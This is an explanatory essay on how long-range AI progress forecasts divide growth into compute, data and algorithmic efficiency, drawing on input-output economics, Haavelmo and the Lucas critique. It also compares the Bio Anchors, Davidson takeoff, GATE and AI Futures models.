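# Detail and Stability in Long-Range Projections of AI Progress

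## The inputs to AI progress and the trade-off in projecting them

Long-range projections of AI progress extend present trends to estimate how far AI will have advanced in ten, twenty or thirty years. Some extend a single overall measure, such as a score on a set of test problems. Many others divide progress into its inputs, chiefly computing power, data, better methods and the work of researchers, then project each input separately and recombine the results. This is called disaggregation, and each separately projected input is a sub-trend. Disaggregation lets a forecaster see why the total grows and which input might run out. But each added sub-trend has its own growth rate, and usually some link to the others, and the forecaster has to assume that all of these hold for the whole period. Over twenty years, that assumption can matter more than anything the forecaster has measured, though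 over three it is often modest.

### The inputs

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

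The data are the examples a model learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10¹³ tokens and noted that developers already train on datasets approaching that size.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or ways of choosing data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these gains as "algorithmic progress". Research labour is the human or AI effort that goes into improving algorithms and hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. For example, a developer who uses ten times as much compute as in the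 base year, with methods twice as efficient, has twenty times the effective compute.

Forecasters care about compute because performance tends to improve by a predictable amount when developers raise training compute tenfold. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Bengio and colleagues report that this one has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but they warn that scaling laws are inferred from past behaviour and may break down at levels of compute or data that nobody has yet tried.

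### Growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a quantity multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years it has multiplied by *g* to the power *t*. Two conversions come up constantly:

- doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. A doubling time of seven months therefore means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

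The table applies the conversions to four rates. The first three come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the fourth, for algorithmic efficiency, is Bengio and colleagues' central figure for language models.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
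| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |

The last column is useful for disaggregated projections. Because growth factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a forecaster can sum the orders of magnitude from each part and see how much each contributes.

### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a statement of what follows if stated trends and relationships continue. It becomes a forecast when its author also claims that they will continue. The distinction comes from population statistics. According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the early demographers called their figures "estimates". The birth rate then rose unexpectedly in the mid-1940s, and the official agencies were left publishing numbers that were plainly wrong. Demand was too strong for them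 to stop, so the agencies relabelled their figures as projections, which only worked out the consequences of stated assumptions. This shielded the agencies from blame, while everybody went on using the figures as before.

Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on population forecasting, go further and call the distinction false. They point out that a projection is correct by definition unless it contains an arithmetical error. But demographers publish only one or a few of the many projections they could compute, and they surely choose the ones they think likely. The same objection applies to anyone who publishes a central scenario for AI in 2045 and then says it is not a prediction. It may even apply to the table above, since Keyfitz counts growth rates and doubling times as implicit projections that lead readers to suppose they will continue indefinitely.

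Still, the two terms are worth keeping apart because they call for different checks. A reader can check today whether a projection follows from its assumptions, but over long horizons it takes many years to learn whether the assumptions hold. Keyfitz observed that unemployment forecasters learn of their errors within months and can correct their methods, whereas demographers wait twenty or thirty years, about the length of a career.

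### Why twenty years is different from three

A small error in a growth rate compounds over time. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has a 90% interval of four to six times a year. After three years, compute would have grown 64 times at the low end and 216 times at the high end, a difference of a little over three times. After twenty years, the two would differ by a factor of about 3,300. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is even less certain. According to Bengio and colleagues, the studies cannot rule out rates from two to six times a year, and results at those two rates would differ by a factor of 27 after three years and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

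This arithmetic is generous because it assumes one true rate that never changes. Twenty years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by nearly 10¹⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost tens of thousands of times the world's present yearly output in twenty years, which nobody could pay. A twenty-year projection therefore needs to account for when and why growth will slow, while a three-year projection can often manage without doing so.

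Forecasters have only a short record to work from. Few trends in AI have fifteen years of measurements behind them, and the three Epoch AI series in the table begin in 2020, 2024 and 2023. A twenty-year projection from the oldest of these would cover more than three times the period it was based on. Growth rates have also changed within these few years. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. A projection that extended the 2023 rate would have been too high by a factor of 2.4 after one year. Bengio and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030, and even over that period they find it plausible either that progress stagnates or that AI systems come to exceed human cognitive performance.

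### Fixed proportions in input-output economics

Economists faced the trade-off between detail and stability in the mid-twentieth century. *Wassily Leontief and the discovery of the input-output approach* (Bjerkholt, 2016) traces input-output economics to two articles Leontief published in 1936 and 1937 and his 1941 book. Its basic tool is a table with a row and a column for every industry. Each cell records how much the row's industry sold to the column's industry in a given year. *Some Basic Problems of Empirical Input-Output Analysis* (Leontief, 1955) describes a typical table as a "voluminous, laboriously compiled collection of statistical data". The American table for 1939 had 38 industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prepared one with 190 for 1947, and by 1955 it was gathering data for about 450.

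To get from a table to a projection, Leontief assumed that each industry buys its inputs in fixed proportions to its output. Christ (1955), in *A Review of Input-Output Analysis*, compares this to having only one recipe for each product. He separates the assumption into two claims, that doubling the output takes exactly double the inputs and that no producer can replace one input with another. If the proportions never change, one year of data is enough to estimate every coefficient in the model, which largely explains why a model with 450 industries seemed feasible.

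Take an economy with two industries, electricity and steel, and measure everything in millions of dollars at constant prices. In the base year the power companies produce 100, of which they sell 60 to steelmakers and 40 to households. The steelmakers produce 120, of which they sell 20 to the power companies and 100 to final buyers. Each unit of steel therefore takes 60/120 = 0.5 units of electricity, and each unit of electricity takes 20/100 = 0.2 units of steel. With *E* for electricity output and *S* for steel output, the whole model is:

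- *E* = 0.5*S* + household demand for electricity
- *S* = 0.2*E* + final demand for steel

If final demand for steel rises from 100 to 190 and household demand for electricity stays at 40, substituting the second equation into the first gives *E* = 0.1*E* + 135, so *E* is 150 and *S* is 220. The calculation includes effects that a casual guess would miss, such as the extra steel that power companies need to make the extra electricity that steelmakers need. For any number of industries, the equations take the form *y* = *Ay* + *f*, where *y* lists the outputs, *A* the coefficients and *f* the final demands. The solution is *y* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix (Lewney, Pollitt and Mercure, 2019, *From input-output to macro-econometric model*).

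Now suppose electricity becomes expensive and the steelmakers switch to imported gas for much of their heat, so that a unit of steel takes only 0.25 units of electricity. Final demand is still exactly what the forecaster expected.

| | Base year | Projection with fixed proportions | Outcome after the switch to gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity output | 100 | 150 | 92 |
| Steel output | 120 | 220 | 208 |

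The forecaster predicted that electricity output would grow by half, but it shrinks by 8%. The steel forecast is also about 6% too high, because power companies that make less electricity buy less steel. A change in one coefficient caused both errors. The model could not have predicted that change because it contains no prices for the steelmakers to respond to.

Combining the industries would not have fixed this. A forecaster who kept only the base-year ratio of total output to total final demand would have projected a combined output of 361, compared with 370 in the detailed projection and an outcome of about 300. But that forecaster would have made no projection for electricity, the least accurate figure in the detailed projection.

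Economists argued over the assumption for years. Paul Samuelson proved that, under certain conditions, producers who can substitute one input for another will still use them in the same proportions whatever final buyers demand. Christ found the theorem of little use here because it requires an economy to have only one scarce resource that no industry produces, and real economies have several, such as the imported gas in the example. Tjalling Koopmans, who directed research at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, held that managers choose among production processes, so the proportions a statistician observes will vary with their choices even if each process has fixed proportions. Akhabbar reconstructs the dispute in *Is the constancy of technical coefficients a matter of tolerance?* Christ thought that only good empirical results, not theory, could justify the assumption.

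Practitioners used it anyway. Christ describes a 1947 study that projected what American buyers would demand at full employment in 1950 and ran those demands through the 1939 table, using recipes that would be eleven years old by then. Later modellers were more careful about time. Input-output modellers met in 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. In *Proceedings of the Fourth IIASA Task Force Meeting on Input-Output Modeling*, Smyshlyaev reports that Clopper Almon's group applied its 425-sector model of the American economy over horizons of three to five years. Douglas Nyhus used a model of Japan for long-term forecasting, but its coefficients changed over time.

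Kelley, Sanderson and Williamson (1983), in *Modeling Growing Economies in Equilibrium and Disequilibrium*, were harsher about the large planning models of the 1970s, which had thousands of equations and even more parameters. They said the builders of these models concentrated on sectoral detail and neglected the people and firms whose actions connect the sectors. Kelley and colleagues were promoting a rival kind of model, so their criticism may be somewhat partisan. Yet Lewney and colleagues, who build on the input-output framework, also call strict proportionality crude, "especially beyond the very short term". They replace many of the fixed coefficients with equations estimated from past behaviour, but concede that these can also fail if behaviour shifts.

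### The same trade-off in a projection of AI

The comparison with AI is an analogy, and the history of input-output tables does not settle how AI will develop, but an example with two inputs shows the resemblance. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 60% of that growth comes from compute and 40% from better methods. A forecaster who knows this and hears that investors are losing patience can lower compute growth to, say, twofold, keep efficiency growth at threefold, and project sixfold growth in effective compute. A forecaster with only the fifteenfold figure would not know how far to cut it.

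The revised figure, however, assumes that compute grows at the new rate, that efficiency grows at the old one, and, most easily overlooked, that efficiency growth does not depend on compute growth. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test new methods. If a shortage of chips cut the growth of efficiency to twofold a year, the total would grow fourfold a year, and after ten years the projection would be too high by a factor of 58. Alternatively, developers who cannot buy more chips might put their best people on efficiency, much as the steelmakers turned to gas. If efficiency then grew fourfold a year, the projection would be too low by a factor of 18 after ten years. These rates are invented, but the problem has the same structure as the electricity example, in which the projection was wrong even though its figure for final demand was accurate.

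Epoch AI reports that developers have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. There are economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. A forecaster who projects training time separately can see this limit, which is not visible in the overall trend for training compute, and may conclude that compute will grow more slowly after 2027. But Epoch AI adds that developers could respond by training on more chips. If they do, that forecaster will have identified the limit correctly but underestimated total compute, and simply extending the overall trend will have given a more accurate forecast.

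## What a projection can hold constant

The forecaster who foresaw the limit on training time assumed that the number of chips would keep growing at a constant rate. That rate changed, but developers still aimed to train the largest model they could afford. Anyone who projects AI progress over decades has to choose among at least four kinds of assumptions about what will stay constant.

### Four kinds of constancy

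| What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|
| A growth rate | Training compute grows fivefold every year |
| A relationship between two quantities | Every tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of points to a test score |
| A rule of choice | Developers always put half of their compute into training and half into experiments |
| The set of inputs and the way they combine | Performance depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and on nothing else |

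Modellers often write a relationship as *Q* = *kX*ᵃ. The exponent *a* is an elasticity: a 1% rise in *X* raises *Q* by about *a*%. If *a* is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in *X* always gives a tenfold rise in *Q*, but the formula doesn't specify how long that takes. Similarly, suppose the test score in the table gains ten points with every tenfold rise in compute. While compute grows fivefold a year, the score gains seven points a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the score gains only three, so the trend in scores changes even though the relationship between score and compute hasn't.

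Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers stayed near that pace for decades while replacing much of the technology they used, including the type of transistor, its shape and the light used to print it. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could also run faster without using more power per unit of area. Transistor counts kept rising after that stopped being true. Anyone who had tied a forecast of transistor counts to one manufacturing technique would have predicted the end of growth too early, probably several times.

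The roboticist Hans Moravec based the forecasts in his 1988 book *Mind Children* on steady growth in computing power. According to Yudkowsky (2021), a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec estimated that a human brain performs ten trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They had passed it by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. Computing power had grown at least as fast as Moravec assumed, and his weak assumption was that engineers with enough hardware would soon find the methods. Yudkowsky also says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Some readers of the essay dispute this, and one cites a passage in the book that points to 2028.

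A rule of choice can also hold while a relationship fails. The steelmakers in the earlier example always bought the cheapest heat, and following this rule led them to halve their use of electricity per unit of steel. In other cases, only the rule fails. Suppose a developer's total compute triples in a year, but the share used for training drops from a half to a quarter because the developer wants to run more experiments. Training compute then grows only 1.5-fold, although chips are as plentiful as the forecaster expected and every scaling law still holds.

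New inputs are harder to anticipate, since a forecaster has no trend to extend for something nobody uses yet. Stone and Brown (1965), in *Behavioural and Technical Change in Economic Models*, complained that economists knew that tastes change and new products appear, but too often projected as if neither happened. They found the problem more pressing in models divided by sector. One likely reason is that a new process that replaces an old one may barely change the total but makes the figures for both sectors wrong.

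### Haavelmo and autonomy

How long a relationship lasts depends partly on what produces it. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944) observed in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* that economists could often fit a very close relationship to one period and then see it break down in the next. He objected to the conclusion that economic life has no constant laws, because no number of failures could establish that. He preferred to ask why particular relationships fail.

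One of Haavelmo's answers concerns a shopper who can say, at today's price, how much she would buy at other prices. Once the price has changed and she has adjusted to it, her answers may change, because she may see things differently from her new position. A statistician can plot what she bought at each past price, but the resulting curve may not describe her next decision. He suggested that adding her starting position to the model as another variable might solve this, but one would have to try it to find out.

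AI developers may resemble the shopper. The record shows how much they spent on training as chips became cheaper. But a company that has since built data centres and signed up millions of customers may respond to the next fall in chip prices quite differently than it did as a small laboratory. It would also be unlikely to return to its old spending if prices rose again.

Haavelmo used the word autonomy for how far a relationship survives changes elsewhere in the system, an idea he shared with his colleague Ragnar Frisch. A relationship's autonomy depends on which changes one considers. The steelmakers' coefficient of 0.5 would survive a jump in demand for steel but not a jump in the price of electricity, while the physics of melting steel would survive both.

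A growth rate extended by itself may easily fail to hold when the processes that produce it change, because it only summarizes their combined effect. Yudkowsky recalls discussing this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at the same pace for decades after AI had matched human intelligence. Yudkowsky asked why AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would not speed it up. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was exactly what would keep it on track. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, since he regarded Moore's law as a "surface phenomenon" of human thinking. Kurzweil could be right if chips become so hard to improve that only much more research can maintain the pace, but he would need a reason to expect the extra research and the extra difficulty to offset each other almost exactly for decades.

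### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made a general argument out of such worries. His target was the practice of using large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the typical model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y* describes the state of the economy, *x* the policies and other conditions imposed from outside, and *ε* random shocks. *θ* stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist runs two different paths of *x* through the model with the same *F* and *θ*. Lucas argued that this is a mistake:

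1. The equations summarise decisions by people and firms, such as how much to consume or invest.
2. People look ahead when they make these decisions, so their choices depend on how they expect *x* to behave.
3. If *x* starts to behave differently, people will revise their expectations.
4. Their decisions will then follow different rules, so *θ* will change along with the policy.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because people may take years to notice that conditions have changed. Lucas himself expected most adaptation to be slow. The argument therefore shows that the estimates can shift, but not how far or how soon they will.

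Lucas's first example was consumption. Suppose people spend a fixed fraction *k* of their permanent income, roughly what they expect to earn on average over the long run. They have to estimate it from what they have earned so far. In his equations, they spend *k*(1 − *βλ*) of an extra dollar earned this year, where *β* reflects how much they care about the future. *λ* is close to 0 when most changes in income last and close to 1 when most are temporary.

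If *k* = 0.9, *β* = 0.95, and lasting and temporary changes in income are typically of equal size, people spend 57 cents of an extra dollar. If the lasting changes shrink to a fifth of the size of the temporary ones, people spend only 20 cents, even though their tastes, *k* and *β*, have not changed. An economist who relied on the 57 cents measured under the old conditions would now predict almost three times the actual effect of a pay rise on spending.

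Lucas admitted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them to correct for recent errors, which suggested to him that *θ* was drifting. If *θ* drifts, a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for the long run.

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how fast AI training compute is growing now, but the growth rate shifts at random each year by about 0.05 orders of magnitude, for instance from fivefold a year to 5.6-fold or 4.5-fold. After three years, the forecast of compute will typically be off by a factor of 1.5. After twenty years it will be off by a factor of nearly 500, because each early shift affects growth in every later year. So a good record over three years is weak evidence that a method will work over twenty.

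### Technical facts and choices

The usual reply to Lucas, and his own, is to build models on relationships that do not depend on anyone's expectations. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) describes these as "deep parameters" that reflect people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. The post argues that the models Lucas's followers built this way are still subject to his critique. Even a relationship that does not depend on expectations can change. Lucas remarked in a footnote that technological change probably makes production relationships wander at random.

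Some relationships in AI are close to technical facts. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), whatever chips cost and whatever investors expect. But this figure depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training it takes fewer operations than training a standard model of the same size.

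Scaling laws are probably the next best candidates. Haavelmo complained that economic theories called for controlled experiments, while the data came from watching events. AI researchers can run controlled experiments by training a series of models with different amounts of compute and keeping everything else the same, so a change in interest rates or export rules should not affect the result. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the record since 2020 and found that the scaling laws had "mostly held" (Alexander, 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). The laws still depend on the methods in use and on a supply of fresh data, and Bengio and colleagues' warning about untried scales applies to them too.

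The price-performance of chips depends partly on physics and manufacturing skill, which limit what a chip can do, and partly on the seller's profit margin, which varies with demand and competition. Researchers produce the gains in algorithmic efficiency, so the pace of those gains depends on how many researchers there are and how much compute they have for experiments. Spending on compute is a choice, and so is its division between training and experiments. To project these choices, a forecaster needs some explanation of why companies and investors will keep behaving as they have.

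### Yudkowsky's paradigm objection

Even a well-tested scaling law describes a particular way of building AI. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky used this point to criticize a well-known 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then projected when a developer could afford it. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She treated better methods as a multiplier on compute, halving the amount needed for the same result every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that a change of paradigm, a basically different way of building AI, does not act as such a multiplier.

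He argues partly from history. When Moravec was writing, chess programs searched through possible moves and needed hardly any training. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models. Researchers had no standard way to turn far more computing power into better results until deep learning, which trains large networks of many layers, provided one. A forecaster in 1988 could hardly have estimated the compute needed for a huge training run, because AI did not yet involve any. Cotra's figures for parameters and training examples might likewise describe things that the first human-level AI does not have.

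Yudkowsky also applied the multiplier to the past. If it were right, researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. He offered both implications as reasons to reject the multiplier.

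To make the objection more precise, suppose an old method gains 10 points on some test with each tenfold increase in compute but never scores above 60. A new method gains 20 points for the same increase.

| Score | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10 |
| 60 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 100 |
| 80 | Out of reach | 10⁵ | None |

A forecaster who uses a single multiplier assumes that the last column has the same number in every row. An example from chess suggests that the number varies. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a much later one. The later program could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, but the old program could not realistically reach modern strength on any amount of hardware. Another participant, Mark Xu, proposed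 that each method has a range over which extra compute helps, and that new methods matter largely because they extend that range.

Yudkowsky makes a point very close to Lucas's. Researchers are "economic agents who look around" for faster and cheaper routes. If present methods would succeed only in 2050 and at enormous cost, researchers have a reason to look for other methods. So the assumption that methods will stay the same is least believable when it produces a distant date.

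One reply is that every new method counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model already includes. Alexander's 2022 post explains this with Go. A program could in principle play by searching every possible game, so later methods only do what was already possible with less computation. But Alexander also parodies the argument with a Victorian scientist who proposes reaching space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so that all later work counts as a search for more efficient ships. Even if one could define a multiplier between a ship and a rocket, nobody could have predicted its size or date from trends in shipbuilding.

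Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report more modestly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), treating it as a tool for informing a view about dates rather than a complete source of them. One could then read the report as giving a rough latest date, since present methods would succeed by then and a new paradigm could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky considered this reading and answered that it assumes present methods would work at all. He suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. That guess now looks wrong, although developers have changed their methods enough since then that nobody has tested it cleanly.

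### The exchange of 2026

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 and argued that the paradigm had not changed. He attributed progress since 2020 to compute and to improvements expressible as multiples of compute. He found only two kinks in the trends. One, in the size of training runs, dates from about 2010, so Cotra had already allowed for it. The other came in 2024 with test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering a question, for example to work through a long chain of reasoning first. Alexander thought this too small to count as a new paradigm. He granted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates than Cotra, since either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

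A critic answered that test-time compute, which lets models work longer on each question, was exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had been talking about. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. The critic attributed much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which changes how compute turns into performance, but admitted that it felt like a smaller change than the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another participant replied that the gain was worth about two years of progress but could not continue for long, because long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person.

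Alexander seems right that this falls short of a new paradigm, because the scaling laws for training still held. But it added an input that Cotra's formula lacked. Whether that matters over twenty years depends on whether the gain keeps growing. If effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, as in the earlier example, a single hundredfold gain brings every later milestone forward by 1.7 years. An input whose contribution doubled every year would add six orders of magnitude over twenty years.

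Yudkowsky also set a weaker condition than Alexander did. He wrote in 2021 that even a fairly small shift within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. On the figures Alexander uses, algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, which easily meets that condition. However, a yearly tripling is still a growth rate, so it is evidence that Cotra assumed too low a rate but does little to show that no rate could have described the change.

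Six years is also a weak test of a claim about thirty. If new paradigms arrived at random, once every fifteen years on average, the chance of seeing none would be 67% over six years but only 14% over thirty.

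## How the main models divide AI progress

Cotra's Bio Anchors report, the target of Yudkowsky's objection, is the least detailed of four well-known models of when AI will match or exceed human abilities. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published the second in January 2023. Epoch AI described the third in a technical paper, *GATE* (2025). The AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, published the fourth, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. The later models mostly take something that Cotra projected at a set rate, such as algorithmic efficiency, and calculate it from other quantities. This usually replaces one assumption about a growth rate with several about how those quantities affect each other.

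### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and based her estimates of the compute it would need on the human brain and on evolution. She estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, but thought that training an AI would probably take far more. Epoch AI's team reused her estimates in *GATE*, putting the centre of her range at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and considering values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

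She then projected three sub-trends and multiplied them:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If effective compute starts at *C* and grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, it reaches a requirement of *T* after (log₁₀ *T* − log₁₀ *C*) ÷ *g* years. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, growing from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10³⁶ takes 31 years. Cutting the requirement tenfold shortens this by two and a half years, while doubling the growth rate shortens it by almost sixteen. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result depends almost entirely on Moore's law.

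Cotra was unsure how much computation would be required, so she used a probability distribution. This gives a probability for each year, with a median of 2052. In her model, the sub-trends don't affect one another, and AI doesn't affect them. Spending and efficiency would continue as before even if AI became hugely profitable or began to do research.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson added those responses. His model runs as a loop:

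1. Spending, chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of human cognitive tasks AI could do. Davidson put the requirement for all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. He guessed that 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take about 10⁴ times less, though he allowed for anything from ten to a billion times less.
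3. Once AI can do 6% of the tasks, investors "wake up" and spending grows faster. Davidson based the new rate on munitions spending in wartime and on past booms in the chip industry.
4. AI takes over its share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up both, and so raises effective compute further.

The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gain in step 4. Davidson represented this with a standard tool from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function. For two equally important kinds of task, with an amount *A* of AI labour on one and *H* of human labour on the other, it is:

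output = (½*A*ᵖ + ½*H*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

The exponent *p*, which economists usually write as ρ, measures how well one kind of work can make up for a lack of the other. Davidson used −0.5, the value he found in the economic settings that seemed most similar. If *A* and *H* both start at 1 and *H* stays there, then even unlimited AI labour raises output only fourfold. The limit would be twofold with −1 and sixteenfold with −0.25. Davidson lets people move to the tasks that remain, which raises these limits.

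AI Futures Project reports that, with the settings Davidson chose, AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2040. Alexander gives 2043, which probably comes from Davidson's simulations, which drew each parameter at random from a range, rather than from the single best-guess run. Either way, AI takes only about three years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them.

Davidson's full model has 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones. Alexander suspects that forecasters with so many parameters reconsider the parameters' values whenever the result looks odd, perhaps without noticing, until it matches prevailing opinion. He also found Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts inconsistent. Davidson's model should give an earlier date than Cotra's because it includes feedback from AI to research, and at first it did. But Cotra, partly persuaded by Davidson's model, then revised her median to 2040, which is earlier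 than the 2043 that Alexander attributes to Davidson.

### GATE

In Davidson's model, investors follow a rule that he wrote in. GATE instead calculates spending. An imaginary social planner divides the world economy's output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms and other capital. The planner aims to give people the most benefit from consumption over time, counting later benefits for less.

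Chips add to the world's stock of compute, of which 30% wears out each year. Expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more, because factories take time to build. Research raises chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, with each gain making the next harder. The planner then splits the effective compute between training new models and running existing ones. At the default settings, the largest training run, *C*, determines the share of tasks that AI can do:

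share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ *C* − 30.6) ÷ (36.5 − 30.6)

The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until training compute reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that adds 15 percentage points, and AI can do every task at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The planner can also let a model work longer on hard tasks. Under the default settings, this can extend the model's abilities as far as about 300 times more training compute would, but each such task then takes up to 100,000 times as much compute to run.

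Finally, people and AI "digital workers" carry out the tasks. A function of the same type as Davidson's combines the results into one measure of labour. Labour, capital and natural resources together produce output. The planner invests part of that output, and the cycle repeats.

With its default settings, Epoch AI's model projects AI that can do everything by 2034, according to AI Futures Project. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that depend on the assumptions, rather than its own view of the future. This makes them projections, although Ahlburg and Lutz would presumably ask why Epoch AI chose those defaults.

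Some of the results are hard to believe. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, admits that at the default settings the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The technical paper estimates that companies were spending about $200 billion a year on compute at the time. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were startled that the default scenario has the world economy grow 23% in 2027.

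Epoch AI partly blames the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The planner also knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, so it has a strong reason to invest long before AI earns anything. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, team members Potlogea and Ho (2025) still took the model as support for much larger investments in AI.

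### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project started from the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, because it doubted that comparisons with the brain were still the best guide to how much compute AI needs. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The project extended the trend to the horizon it thought a system would need to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It called such a system an automated coder.

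Their model projects the company's compute and its human research staff separately and feeds both into another loop. Staff, AI labour and compute for experiments together produce gains in algorithmic efficiency. These gains, multiplied by training compute, raise effective compute, which lengthens the time horizon and improves what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Better coding and better taste speed up research. The milestone after the automated coder is a system with the research taste of the best human researchers, and the last is superintelligence, a system much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

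In the preferred version, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If every doubling took six months, only ten would fit, and the horizon would grow about a thousandfold.

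Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to constant doubling times while keeping his other settings delayed the projected arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster recent rate of one doubling every four months, the date became 2030. He is just as unsure what horizon an automated coder needs, and wonders whether one month is enough or a hundred years is necessary. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take about three and a half years at the recent rate.

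With his colleague Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland then adjusted for what the model leaves out, which moved his own median to mid-2032.

### What each model holds fixed

The goals in the table differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. An AI company could automate its coding years before AI can do every task in the economy.

| | Cotra | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures Model |
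|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enough compute to train transformative AI | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | AI that can do all tasks in the economy | AI that can do all of an AI company's coding |
| Original median | 2052 | 2040 or 2043 | 2034 at default settings | Late 2030 with Lifland's settings |
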